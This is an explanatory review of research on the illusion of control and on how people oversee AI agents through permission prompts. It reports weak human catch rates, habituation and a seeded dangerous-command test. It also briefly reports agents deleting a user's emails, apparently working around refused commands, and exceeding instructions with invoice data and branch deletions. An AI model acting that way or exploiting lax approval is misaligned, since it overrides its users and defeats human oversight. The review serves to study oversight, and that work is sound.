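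The simulation reproduced only part of the effect. On the researchers' index of bias, where zero means no bias and a negative number means a tendency to claim control, the real participants averaged −0.71 and the simulated ones −0.22. A second model better explained why some people made the mistake more than others. It treated each decision as a gradual build-up of evidence, and its predictions accounted for 66.5% of the differences in bias between participants. Adding predictions from a version that allowed for an initial leaning towards "I was in control" raised this only to 66.9%. Yon and colleagues conclude that illusions of control can arise from sensitivity to chance correlations. They point out that people may also feel confident before they've seen any outcome, as Langer's ticket holders did.

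Chance correlations are most misleading in short samples. Suppose again that each booking has a 75% chance of being correct, with or without the traveller's extra line. After four trips with the line and four without, there is about a 34% chance that the share of correct bookings will be at least 25 percentage points higher with the line. After 20 trips of each kind, the chance of a gap that large in the line's favour is about 5%. Even a traveller who compares the two groups fairly after eight trips could easily conclude that the line works.

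### Paying for control that isn't there

People who say they feel in control may not believe it enough to act on it. Tobias-Webb and colleagues argue that a convincing illusion of control should make someone willing to give something up for that control. In an earlier dice experiment they cite, 67% of people chose to roll the die themselves when it was free, but only 12% would pay extra to do so.

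Their own test used the same 78 students who did the light-bulb task. A computer dealt 13 cards face down in a circle, some under a "win" segment and others under a "loss" segment. Students won £1 if the ace was under the win segment and lost £1 if it was under the loss segment. On some trials students could not move the segments, on some they could rotate them for free, and on others they could pay ten pence to rotate them. The experimenters had set the number of wins in advance, so paying only reduced a student's earnings.

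Students paid on 19.4% of the trials where they could. About a third (36%) paid at least five times, and another third never paid. Before seeing the cards, they rated their confidence of winning from 0 to 100. Confidence was about 3.5 points higher when they rotated the segments than when the segments were fixed, whether or not they had paid. This difference is small, and the ratings measure expected success rather than felt control. When asked afterwards how much extra control rotating had given them, students averaged only 1.94 on a scale from 1 to 5.

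A student was more likely to pay on trials where they felt confident. But the students whose confidence rose most from rotating the segments did not reliably pay more often (r = 0.17, not statistically significant). Students who overestimated their control over the light bulb more tended to pay more often (r = 0.34), though this explained only about 12% of the variation. Intentional binding, the shortened perceived gap between an action and its effect, was almost unrelated to any of these measures. Finding an illusion of control on one measure therefore can't establish that the others would show it too.

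### When people underestimate their control

Most of these experiments gave people no real control and had them rate their control on a scale that started at zero, so any error had to be an overestimate. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) argued in *Keeping the illusion of control under control* that this design had created a misleading impression, and ran three studies that included high levels of control.

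Collins (2016), in a blog post also called *The illusion of the illusion of control*, describes a task in which people clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen. People overestimated their control when the click worked 0% or 15% of the time and underestimated it at 85%. They judged it accurately at 100%, perhaps because a click that never fails leaves little doubt.

The 2011 data are open to question. On Many Co-Authors, a site where Francesca Gino's collaborators record where the data in their joint papers came from, Don Moore wrote in April 2024 that Gino handled all the data files for this paper and that he never had access to the raw data. The pattern doesn't rest on those data alone, though. Moore adds that a direct replication of the second study largely reproduced its results. In a separate dissertation on depression and judgements of control, Cobbs also found that people overestimated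 their control when it was low and underestimated it when it was high.

Noisy judgement could produce this pattern in two ways. The first is that the scale only runs from 0 to 100. Suppose people have no control, and their private estimates are equally likely to be 20 points too high or 20 points too low. Half of them report 20. The others would report −20 if they could, but have to answer 0. The average is 10, even though nobody had a bias towards feeling in control. At the top of the scale, the same process pulls the average below 100.

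The other comes from how people sensibly deal with uncertainty. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy base a theory of overconfidence on the idea that people often have imperfect information. Someone unsure how much control a button gives them has reason to combine what they saw with a prior guess. If the guess is 50% and they move 70% of the way from it to the true value, they will estimate 25.5% when their real control is 15%, and 74.5% when it is 85%. The same habit therefore leads them to overestimate low control and underestimate high control.

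Noise doesn't fully explain why frequent success feels like control. In the light-bulb task, chance correlations should have been about equally common whether the bulb lit on 25% or 75% of trials, because the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.1875 in both cases. Yet students' ratings rose from 15 to 43 when they were winning money. The extra weight people give to coincidences may plausibly explain this rise.

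Underestimating control can keep people from acting. An overseer who believes the stop button does nothing may not press it. *Illusions of Control*, a post on Don Moore's website, describes an experiment in which some participants read that the American Medical Association had classified obesity as a disease. Obese participants who read this became less inclined to diet.

### Which of these conditions agent oversight shares

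None of these experiments involved an AI agent, so applying them to overseers is an inference. The inference is strongest for the effect of frequent good outcomes. An agent that books most trips correctly will do so whether or not anyone supervises it closely, and its user will see one good result after another. Some apparent successes may also contain errors that nobody has found yet, like the fruit-fly result that the biology lab at first accepted. The illusion should depend on how often things seem to go well, so results with undetected errors should contribute to it too.

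Overseers also act often, at least when the agent keeps asking for approval, and they seldom see what would have happened had they done nothing. Early success is common too. Summer Yue had used OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks before it deleted her real emails. Many people will judge an agent after only a few tasks, when coincidence is hardest to distinguish from real influence. They also usually want the outcome. *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency* lists this desire and practice among the conditions that earlier studies have linked to illusory control.

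Choice is a weaker reason to expect people to overestimate their control. Klusowski and colleagues' results give little basis for assuming that choosing settings by itself makes people feel in control, whether or not the settings do anything. People may still choose settings they already believe will work. Delegating the task doesn't rule out an illusion of control, since people have also shown one when someone else rolled the dice for them.

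The largest difference from the laboratory is that overseers often have some control. On Gino and colleagues' account, someone who rewrites half of an agent's draft emails has a great deal of control and would be more likely to underestimate it, while someone who approves everything unread has almost none and would be more likely to overestimate it. To tell which error a given overseer is more likely to make, researchers would need to know how much control that person really has. *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* observes that they almost never know this outside the laboratory.

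## How felt control changes when a machine does part of the work

Experiments on automation avoid part of this difficulty because the experimenter decides how much of a task the machine does, and so knows roughly how much is left to the person. But their results conflict. In *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) describe some studies in which automation lowered people's sense of agency and others in which it raised it. Some researchers asked people how much control they had. Others measured intentional binding by asking people to estimate the delay between an action and its effect; a shorter estimate means stronger binding.

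### Handing over a task step by step

The best-known evidence that felt control falls comes from a flight simulator. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, asked 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at flying, to supervise a simulated aircraft. Now and then another aircraft appeared on its path. Avoiding it took three steps: choosing a new heading, entering it with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to put it into effect. Between 0.75 and 2.25 seconds later, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked. The researchers compared four levels of automation:

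- The participant chose the heading, entered it and pressed the button.
- The computer chose the heading, and the participant entered it and pressed the button.
- The computer chose and entered the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
- The computer did everything while the participant watched.

With each step towards full automation, people estimated a longer delay before the message and gave lower ratings, on a scale from 0 to 3, of how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre. Within each person, the two measures were strongly negatively correlated (−0.84 on average), although each correlation was based on only four points. At the shortest delay, automation had no significant effect on people's estimates.

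Pressing a button to accept a heading the computer has already entered is a lot like answering a permission prompt. People had a weaker sense of causing the manoeuvre when they accepted a heading this way than when they entered it themselves, but a stronger sense than when they only watched.

Berberian and colleagues observe that people's ratings of their control tracked how much they actually had. This is broadly true, but the ratings also fell when the computer, which was already choosing the heading, took over the scroll wheel. Turning the wheel had taken effort but given people little extra influence over where the aircraft went, so they may have counted effort as control.

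The ratings have another weakness. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) warn in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* that people who notice several experimental conditions tend to rate them differently even when the conditions feel the same. These ratings covered four conditions on a four-point scale, so a participant could easily have given each condition a different number.

*Human-machine sense of agency* (Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes, 2021) later found the same pattern in binding. Participants reproduced the delay between a key press and a tone. They decided to press the key themselves, the computer warned them to press it, or the computer pressed it. They also had to remember two or eight letters. Binding was strongest with the least automation and the lightest memory load. The effect of memory load matters for overseers because they often have other work to do while an agent runs.

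Help with a movement can weaken binding too, but perhaps only past a certain point. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) describes an experiment that Coyle and others published in 2012. Twenty-four people moved a mouse pointer to whichever of two targets they liked and heard a beep shortly after hitting it. The computer pulled the pointer towards the nearest target with no, mild, medium or high force. A low level of assistance preserved people's sense of agency, and a high level reduced it.

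People underestimated the delay before the beep by about 17 milliseconds with no help and 16 with mild help. They overestimated it by about 10 milliseconds with medium help and 5 with high help. Binding therefore dropped in one step, between mild and medium help, instead of declining steadily. Participants' comments suggest that they had noticed even the mild help, so noticing it wasn't enough to weaken binding. Binding weakened even though participants chose the target themselves at every level and the computer took over only some of the steering.

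### When better results feel like more control

*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) found that machine help could raise felt control. Sixty people, 30 in each of two experiments, used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably across a screen. A computer secretly reduced their errors by a set percentage or, in some conditions, increased them. After each trial of about 17 seconds, participants rated their control of the cursor and their performance from 1 to 7.

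This design makes it possible to work out how much influence people really had. If *a* is the level of automation, written as a fraction, the cursor appeared at:

target + (1 − *a*) × (joystick position − target)

Suppose the joystick alone would have put the cursor 100 pixels to the left of the target. At 33% automation, the cursor appeared 67 pixels to the left, and at 90%, 10 pixels. At automation level *a*, a hand movement had (1 − *a*) times its normal effect on the cursor. The table lists this multiplier next to the ratings.

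| Automation | Effect of a hand movement, compared with manual control | Rated control, compared with manual control |
|---|---|---|
| −66% (hindering) | 166% | Lower |
| −33% (hindering) | 133% | No significant difference |
| 33% | 67% | Higher |
| 66% | 34% | No significant difference |
| 80%, 85% and 90% | 20%, 15% and 10% | No significant difference |
| 95% | 5% | Lower |
| Full | 0% | Lower |

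Ueda and colleagues conclude that the sense of agency grew with automation and began to decline beyond 90%. More precisely, ratings rose up to 33% automation, then levelled off, and were clearly below the manual level only at 95% and above. At 33%, people had lost a third of their influence over the cursor but felt more in control than they did with manual control. At 90%, they had lost nine tenths of it, and their ratings were still not detectably below the manual level. With a sample of 30, this doesn't prove that they felt exactly as much in control as with manual control, but their felt control clearly did not fall as their real control did.

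The ratings followed success much better, at least up to 66% automation. The hindering conditions are especially telling. When the computer enlarged people's errors by 66%, each hand movement had more effect than usual, yet people felt less in control because the cursor kept missing the target. (One could reply that an oversensitive joystick gives less useful control, in the way that a twitchy steering wheel does.)

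People could take better performance for control because they saw only the combined result of their movement and the computer's correction, not where their joystick alone would have put the cursor. If they had tried to follow the target and the cursor did follow it, their own skill was a reasonable explanation. It stopped being reasonable when the correction became very large. People's recorded joystick movements strayed further from the target as automation increased, until at full automation they clearly failed to follow it. By then the difference between the hand's movement and the cursor's was hard to miss. In a later analysis of the same data, Ueda and colleagues found that ratings were lower when this difference was larger, which fits the comparator account. They also suggest that people gave the difference more weight as it became clearer, as cue integration would predict.

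A computer's help can make people feel more in control even when they know about it. Ueda and colleagues describe experiments by Wen and others in which people pressed left and right keys to steer a dot into a square. In one condition, the computer ignored key presses that would have moved the dot away from the square. People reported more control in this condition than when the computer obeyed every key press, even when the experimenters told them about the help. Wen and colleagues' review concludes that reaching an intended goal can produce a strong sense of agency even when the movement doesn't match what the person predicted. They suggest that what matters most for a driver in a partly automated car may be whether the car goes where the driver intended.

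Some of the effect may come from how Ueda and colleagues measured it. Their participants rated both control and performance after every trial, so feeling that a trial went well may have raised both ratings. Still, the two ratings diverged at high automation, where participants rated the cursor's performance high but their own control lower.

An AI agent can help the way the computer that ignored wrong key presses did. Suppose the traveller types the wrong date for the Lisbon conference, and the agent corrects it from the calendar without saying so. The trip goes well, and the traveller may feel more in control because the agent didn't do as they said. This is an inference from experiments with cursors and dots, but both cases involve a person who is trying, a correction they don't see, and a good result.

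Pagliari and colleagues describe illusions of control as commonplace when people work with automated systems. They also see a possible benefit, since an operator who feels in control may stay engaged and notice errors sooner. Deliberately creating the illusion raises ethical questions, however, and the benefit would depend on the operator being able to act on an error, which someone moving a disconnected joystick cannot do.

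### Unreliable help

Good results do not always strengthen the sense of agency. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) found that the most accurate assistant produced the weakest binding. The study analysed data from 34 people who watched a cloud of dots drift left or right and then pressed an arrow key to avoid it. On some trials they chose the key themselves, and on others they had to press the key the system had already chosen. The system was on average less accurate than the participants, about as accurate, or more accurate, and on half the trials it displayed its confidence in its choice. A sound followed the key press, and participants estimated the delay.

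On average, people underestimated the delay by 159 milliseconds with the least reliable system and by 127 with the most reliable one. Reliability made a difference only when the system displayed its confidence, where the averages were 184 and 121 milliseconds. Meanwhile, people rated the most reliable system much more useful (67 against 45).

Vantrepotte and colleagues think that an unreliable system makes people put more effort into the task, and that binding reflects this effort. This is plausible, and the usefulness scores show that people could tell a good system from a bad one. But the researchers didn't ask participants how much control they felt, because they worried the question would sway opinions of the system. So we don't know whether the participants with the strongest binding would have said they felt most in control.

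Other parts of the data are harder to explain. When the system didn't display its confidence, binding was stronger if the system had chosen the key (156 milliseconds) than if the participant had (121). From the flight simulator results, one would expect the opposite. And according to the abstract, the sense of agency was stronger with the system that explained itself, but in the analysis, displaying confidence had no significant overall effect on binding.

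People estimated the time between a key press and a neutral sound, which followed the press whether or not they had avoided the cloud. Their estimates may therefore be weak evidence of how much control they felt over getting the answer right.

### Giving an instruction

A person using a joystick is still doing the task, however much help they get, but someone who tells an agent to book a flight has handed the task over. Using an agent this way is most like telling another person to do something.

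Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014), in *Action and perception in social contexts*, studied this with pairs of volunteers. One person, the leader, pressed a key whenever they liked, which caused a tone. The other, the follower, had to press a second key as soon as they heard it. Both then estimated the delay between the leader's key press and the tone, and the delay between the tone and the follower's key press. In the first experiment, with 28 people, leaders gave shorter estimates than followers for both delays. Leaders therefore showed binding, relative to followers, for another person's response to their action.

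The second experiment added a tone caused by the follower's key press. Leaders again gave shorter estimates than followers for the two earlier delays, but both groups gave similar estimates for the delay between the follower's press and its tone. The leaders' sense of agency seemed to extend to the follower's action but not to its effect. Pfister and colleagues suggest this may be because leaders knew that the follower had caused the last tone, because it came later, or because other events had happened in between. The researchers didn't ask participants how much control they felt. The evidence is also fairly thin, since three of the four differences between leaders and followers only just reached statistical significance in one-tailed tests.

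Even so, the leader had real control over that last tone, because it would not have sounded unless the leader had pressed the key.

Didion and colleagues replaced the follower with a computer. Their first study ran online and stayed close to Pfister and colleagues' procedure. Participants pressed a key and heard a beep, then a synthetic voice said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square on the screen moved in that direction. In one condition they pressed an arrow key and the voice repeated their choice. In the other they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. The 35 people in the analysis underestimated the delay before the beep, judged the delay before the voice about correctly, and overestimated the delay between the voice and the movement. Choosing the direction themselves made no difference to these estimates.

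Didion and colleagues saw two problems with this task. The beep separated the instruction from the computer's response, and participants had no reason to care where the square went. In the second study, they removed the beep and turned the task into a game in which a ghost-like character moved left or right and gained or lost ten points. Participants again gave either a specific instruction with an arrow key or a general one with the space bar, and the voice answered directly. They estimated delays and rated how much they had caused the character's movement, from 0 ("I did not cause the movement") to 4 ("It was me who caused the movement").

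The analysis included 47 people. Their error for the delay between the key press and the computer's voice was −41.9 milliseconds, which indicates binding. For the delay between the voice and the character's movement, it was about +31 milliseconds, which did not differ significantly from zero. Again, it made no difference to these errors whether the instruction was specific, but the ratings did differ. People who had given a specific instruction mostly said they had caused the movement, while people who had pressed the space bar mostly said they hadn't.

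On this evidence, people who give a computer a specific instruction may lack an immediate feeling of having caused the outcome and still judge that they caused it. Their judgement was correct, because the character went left or right depending on which key they pressed. On 99% of trials, they chose the direction that earned points. When they pressed the space bar, they had no control over whether they won or lost.

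If the question is taken literally, though, the people who pressed the space bar were wrong. They were asked whether they had caused the character to move, and it moved only because they had pressed a key. They probably thought the question was about where it went, which is more sensible to care about. In contingency terms, ΔP for the character moving at all was 1 with either kind of key, but only the arrow keys gave any control over the direction. So the accuracy of someone's felt control can depend on which outcome they have in mind. For example, a traveller who tells an agent "get me to Lisbon" causes the trip but has little say in which flight the agent picks.

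After a general instruction, people gave low ratings for how much the movement felt like their own, whether the character had gained or lost points. In the joystick and light-bulb experiments, by contrast, good results raised felt control. Perhaps the voice in this experiment made it too obvious that the computer had picked the direction.

The binding results need more caution than the ratings. Didion and colleagues first used a regression to remove the effect of the delay's actual length. The errors left over from a regression average zero across the data it fits, so a negative error for one delay tends to come with a positive error for the other. The results show that binding was stronger for the computer's response than for the outcome, but they are weaker evidence that the outcome had no binding at all. Participants also never estimated the whole delay from their own key press to the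 character's movement. The second delay ran from the computer's action to its effect, so estimates of it don't directly test whether people linked their own action to the outcome.

Other research on delegation has found similar results. Pagliari and colleagues cite work by Caspar and others in which people had a weaker sense of agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves. Didion and colleagues describe a study by Obhi and Hall in which people shared a task with a computer. They didn't show the binding that people had shown with a human partner, but they said they had caused the outcome when the experimenters told them they had.

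### A partner that might step in

Some agents can act before their overseer does, for instance by cancelling a duplicate booking that the traveller was about to cancel. Two online experiments come close to this situation. Le, Burke and Bayliss, in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, asked people to stop a growing circle by pressing a key. People lost fewer points the longer they waited, but they lost the most if the circle turned red. Sometimes they worked alone, and sometimes with "Bobby", a simple program shown as a smiling cartoon face, which could also stop the circle. Bobby acted on 30% of trials, once the circle was nearly full size.

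The second experiment added a condition in which Bobby only watched. Participants rated their control from 1 to 100 and held down a key to reproduce the delay between the tone marking the stop and the circle's change of colour. The table covers only trials in which the participant stopped the circle. A reproduced delay below 1 is shorter than the real one, and lower values indicate stronger binding.

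| | Rated control, experiment 1 (123 people) | Reproduced delay ÷ real delay | Rated control, experiment 2 (102 people) | Reproduced delay ÷ real delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 69 | 0.98 | 72 | 0.89 |
| Bobby watching | not tested | not tested | 70 | 0.87 |
| Bobby able to act | 63 | 0.91 | 62 | 0.84 |

When Bobby could step in, people reported less control, but their binding became stronger. When Bobby only watched, neither measure differed significantly from when people worked alone. The drop in reported control is well supported, but the change in binding is much less certain. The statistical evidence for it was weak even with both experiments combined, and binding when Bobby could step in did not differ significantly from binding when Bobby only watched.

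Le and colleagues explain the lower ratings as a diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less responsible when somebody else could act. They point out that participants could always press the key, with or without Bobby. But real control also depends on what would have happened if they had done nothing. A participant who did nothing would always have got a red circle when working alone, but would have avoided it about 30% of the time with Bobby. Pressing the key in time therefore raised the chance of avoiding the red circle by 100 percentage points for participants working alone and by about 70 for those working with Bobby. Participants were right to report less control with Bobby, although it isn't clear that they reasoned this way.

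Participants judged their control less accurately when they had none. In another condition of the first experiment, they only watched the circle stop by itself, yet they rated their control at 32 out of 100 on average.

Le and colleagues suggest that binding was stronger because people had more choice when they could have left the job to Bobby, or because they had more need to distinguish their own actions from a partner's. The first explanation doesn't fit well with Vantrepotte and colleagues' finding that binding was sometimes stronger when people had no choice.

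How people think of the machine may also affect how much control they feel. Le and colleagues describe experiments by Ciardo and others in which people had to stop a balloon from bursting. Participants reported less control when a robot could also stop it, but not when a mechanical pump took the robot's place. An agent that writes in full sentences and explains its plans probably seems more like the robot than the pump, so its users may be quicker to share credit with it. In Le and colleagues' own sample, however, people who were more inclined to see machines as human-like didn't respond differently to Bobby.

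### Why the results conflict

Ratings and binding can move in opposite directions, as they did with Bobby, so some of the conflict comes from comparing studies that measured different things. Wen and colleagues suggest that ratings depend more on inference, expectation and bias, while binding may reflect how a causal link affects the perception of time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because results also conflict between studies that used the same measure. Ratings fell with automation in the flight simulator but rose with it, up to a point, in the joystick task. Binding weakened as the simulator took over but strengthened when the dot-avoidance system chose the key without showing its confidence.

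The ratings most likely differed because some tasks made it easier for people to distinguish their own contribution from the machine's. The flight simulator took over whole steps, and participants could see which ones. The joystick task blended the person's movement with the computer's correction, so participants couldn't see which part was theirs, and the correction made the result look better. In Didion and colleagues' game, the contributions were again easy to distinguish, and people judged their share of the outcome sensibly. The wording of the questions may also have contributed. Berberian and colleagues asked how strongly people had caused a manoeuvre, while Ueda and colleagues asked how far a cursor was under their control. A driver using cruise control could reasonably answer "not much" to the first question and "completely" to the second.

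The results on binding are harder to reconcile, partly because people timed a success message in one study, a neutral sound in another and a computer's voice in a third. Differences in effort don't clearly explain the conflict. Binding weakened when Zanatto and colleagues gave people more letters to remember. Vantrepotte and colleagues attribute stronger binding to greater effort, but making their dot task harder had no significant overall effect on binding.

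If the explanation for the ratings is right, the same agent could lead users to overrate their contribution in one task and underrate it in another. When the agent rewrites a user's draft email, it blends the user's words with its own, and a good email may feel more like the user's own work than it is. When it searches for, compares and books flights while displaying each step, the user can see how little they did and may underrate the influence of having specified the flight. However, Didion and colleagues' results suggest that most people would give themselves credit for a specific instruction.

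None of these tasks used a modern AI agent, and Didion and colleagues say their own findings may not carry over to personal agents. In the simulator and the instruction experiments, the effect followed within about two seconds. The computer in the instruction game could be given only two instructions, and it always followed them exactly. An agent has to interpret what a person wants, and it can return a plausible result that departs from the instruction. People who correctly judged that the computer had done what they told it to might make the same judgement about an agent that had not followed their instructions.

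## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Most of the evidence on how people oversee real AI agents concerns permission prompts, and most of it comes from programmers using coding agents. These agents write software by editing files and running commands on the programmer's computer. A prompt lets the programmer stop a command before it runs, but this gives them real control only if they would refuse a bad command.

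### From request to click

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks it to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in one file. Then:

1. The agent turns the request into a command. In this case, it writes a short script that checks that the file exists, makes the replacement and searches the file to show the result.
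2. The program that runs the agent's commands decides whether to ask the user. If a rule already allows the command, no prompt appears.
3. The agent stops, and the user sees the script with a question about whether to run it.
4. The user works out what the script would do, or doesn't, and clicks.
5. The script runs and the file changes.

The user wanted the edit to the script, but approved it by clicking "yes, and don't ask again" for the editing tool. That click also allowed the agent to use the tool on other files later without asking for approval.

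Some users rely on written instructions to hold an agent back, as Summer Yue did when she told OpenClaw to confirm before acting. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In 28 of them, an instruction had dropped out of the agent's working memory during a long session, as Yue's apparently did.

Refusing an action may not prevent its effect either. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026. One had refused several requests from Codex while debugging a program. Codex then stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner felt that it had found a way around the refusals. It might have found a harmless alternative, as its designers would want, but the practitioner couldn't tell. Counting refused commands may therefore overstate how much a person prevented.

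### Commands whose effects are hard to read

Most approval prompts in today's agents show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Reading that line carefully may not be enough to judge the request. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in setup.py, so the user would have to open the file and understand the code. A command that builds software can also run code hidden in a component that a stranger wrote.

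Sometimes the command is clear, but the user has to notice that it does more than they asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent issued a command to delete branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

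In other cases, the danger comes from an earlier step. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request suggests that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

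Hossain and colleagues tested how much the missing information matters. They had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe, using one of four prompt designs. The table covers three of the designs; the fourth arranged the information from the last row's design differently.

| What the prompt displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
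|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |

Volunteers with the short description approved far more safe requests than unsafe ones, so they weren't approving blindly. But they still approved more than half of the unsafe requests, even though judging requests was their only task and unsafe requests were common. Volunteers with the most information approved about a third of the unsafe requests and took more than twice as long. Only 20 people used each design, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

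The volunteers also reported how confident they were, which is this experiment's closest measure of felt control. Hossain and colleagues scored these reports with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Volunteers with the short description were right 68.3% of the time and scored 0.210. That is barely better than the score of about 0.217 (0.683 × 0.317) they would have received if they had all stated 68.3% confidence every time.

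Being confident in a decision isn't the same as feeling in control of an agent, but people whose confidence is a poor guide to whether they decided correctly will probably also struggle to judge how much control they have.

### More prompts than anyone can read

Reading every prompt takes a long time. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use of Codex, in which 720 of 10,000 actions would have stopped to wait for a person under manual approval. Answering those prompts would take 3.2 hours at 16 seconds each, the median time for the short description in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, and nearly eight hours at 39 seconds each. These estimates combine data from two very different settings, so they are only a rough guide.

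One of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. Some people respond by turning the prompts off. In Zhong and colleagues' analysis, what users did or could see when reviewing actions contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the command. (Six reports must have involved both.)

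These numbers don't measure how often prompts fail. The reports came mostly from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and a person who refuses a bad command usually has no accident to report. Only 158 of the 290 reports described confirmed harm; the rest demonstrated an attack or pointed out a weakness. The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent do much of the labelling while they reviewed its output. Zhong and colleagues blamed the AI model in 168 reports and the program running its commands in 218, often alongside other causes, so the user's part wasn't the most common cause.

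Still, the 80 reports show a weakness in studies that look only at how people respond to prompts. Someone who has turned prompts off never approves a dangerous command, because they are never asked to. They no longer control individual actions, though they may still be able to stop the agent or undo its work.

### Habit and pressure to keep working

People who leave the prompts on may gradually stop reading them. Psychologists call this habituation, a weakening response to something repeated, and earlier research has found it with computer security warnings. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees worried about permissions at first, but said the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". In a later survey by the same team, 33.6% of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time.

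Deadlines have a similar effect. Another interviewee often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish something. A third said that, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, they decided to read nothing and only test the result. Refusing a request also takes more time or effort than approving it. Approval restarts the work at once, while a refusal usually means explaining what was wrong or waiting for the agent to try something else.

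In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found signs of the same pressure in a survey of 203 developers. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found approval requests and other interruptions more mentally demanding were somewhat more likely to agree (ρ = 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The question was about accepting finished code, so the result is indirect evidence about permission prompts.

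In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. This extra care should help when a command obviously deletes files, but less when a harmless-looking script deletes them.

### The planted command

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). An earlier Anthropic post about Claude Code put the figure at 93%. However, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole piece of work. Anthropic takes the high approval rate for single actions as a sign that many people click by reflex.

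The contrast with plans is suggestive, but approving a plan differs from approving a single action in more than the attention people give it. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so it gives the user more to disagree with. People may also reject a plan because they want to change part of it, even if they haven't spotted a danger.

Anthropic's stronger evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. This was a seeded test action, a harmless item that looks dangerous, placed among real ones to see whether the overseer catches it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

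Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated check, which blocked 937.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers therefore caught almost nothing that the check missed. Testers who saw the command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

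Habituation would produce that drop, but so could tiredness or a wish to finish. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people, not the same person's attention over time. If careless testers tended to work through more prompts, that would explain part of the drop.

The experiment came close to measuring real control, because it counted how often a person's decision would have stopped a dangerous command that otherwise would have run. It didn't measure how much control the testers felt they had, so it can't establish that they overestimated their control. Anthropic also didn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the check blocked in this study, which matters because an overseer who refused every command would have scored 100%.

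The results also call for caution because Anthropic had an interest in manual approval looking weak. It published them in the announcement that made the automated check the default for many customers. In addition, the testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. Having no files to lose may have made them less careful, although knowing that someone was evaluating them could have had the opposite effect.

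Anthropic found that people approve harmful actions in real work. It had an AI model grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Flagged sessions aren't typical, so the rate in everyday use is probably much lower.

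Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about the security of coding agents, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. He points out that the automated check still let through 11% of the commands.

### One thousand clicks

Approving an agent's actions one at a time can feel effective even when it changes very little. Suppose an agent asks to take 1,000 actions, 10 of which are dangerous. If the overseer approves all 990 harmless actions and blocks 13.6% of the dangerous ones, the share Anthropic's testers blocked, about nine dangerous actions still go ahead.

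Without an overseer, 990 of 1,000 actions would turn out well, or 99.0%. This overseer blocks between one and two of the dangerous actions. If a blocked danger counts as a good outcome, the share rises to about 99.14%. The difference, which is the contingency (ΔP) between having this overseer and getting a good outcome, is only about 0.0014.

The overseer, however, clicks "approve" about 999 times and sees a good result after 990 of those clicks, so more than 99% of them seem to work. In the light-bulb task, frequent success made students feel some control over a bulb they couldn't influence. Nobody has run that experiment with permission prompts, but such a long run of success would probably affect how much control people felt.

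The next table compares overseers who block different shares of the dangerous actions. The last column gives the chance that none of 50 actions does harm, if each has a 1% chance of being dangerous.

| Dangerous actions the overseer blocks | Good outcomes | Chance of no harm in 50 actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 61% |
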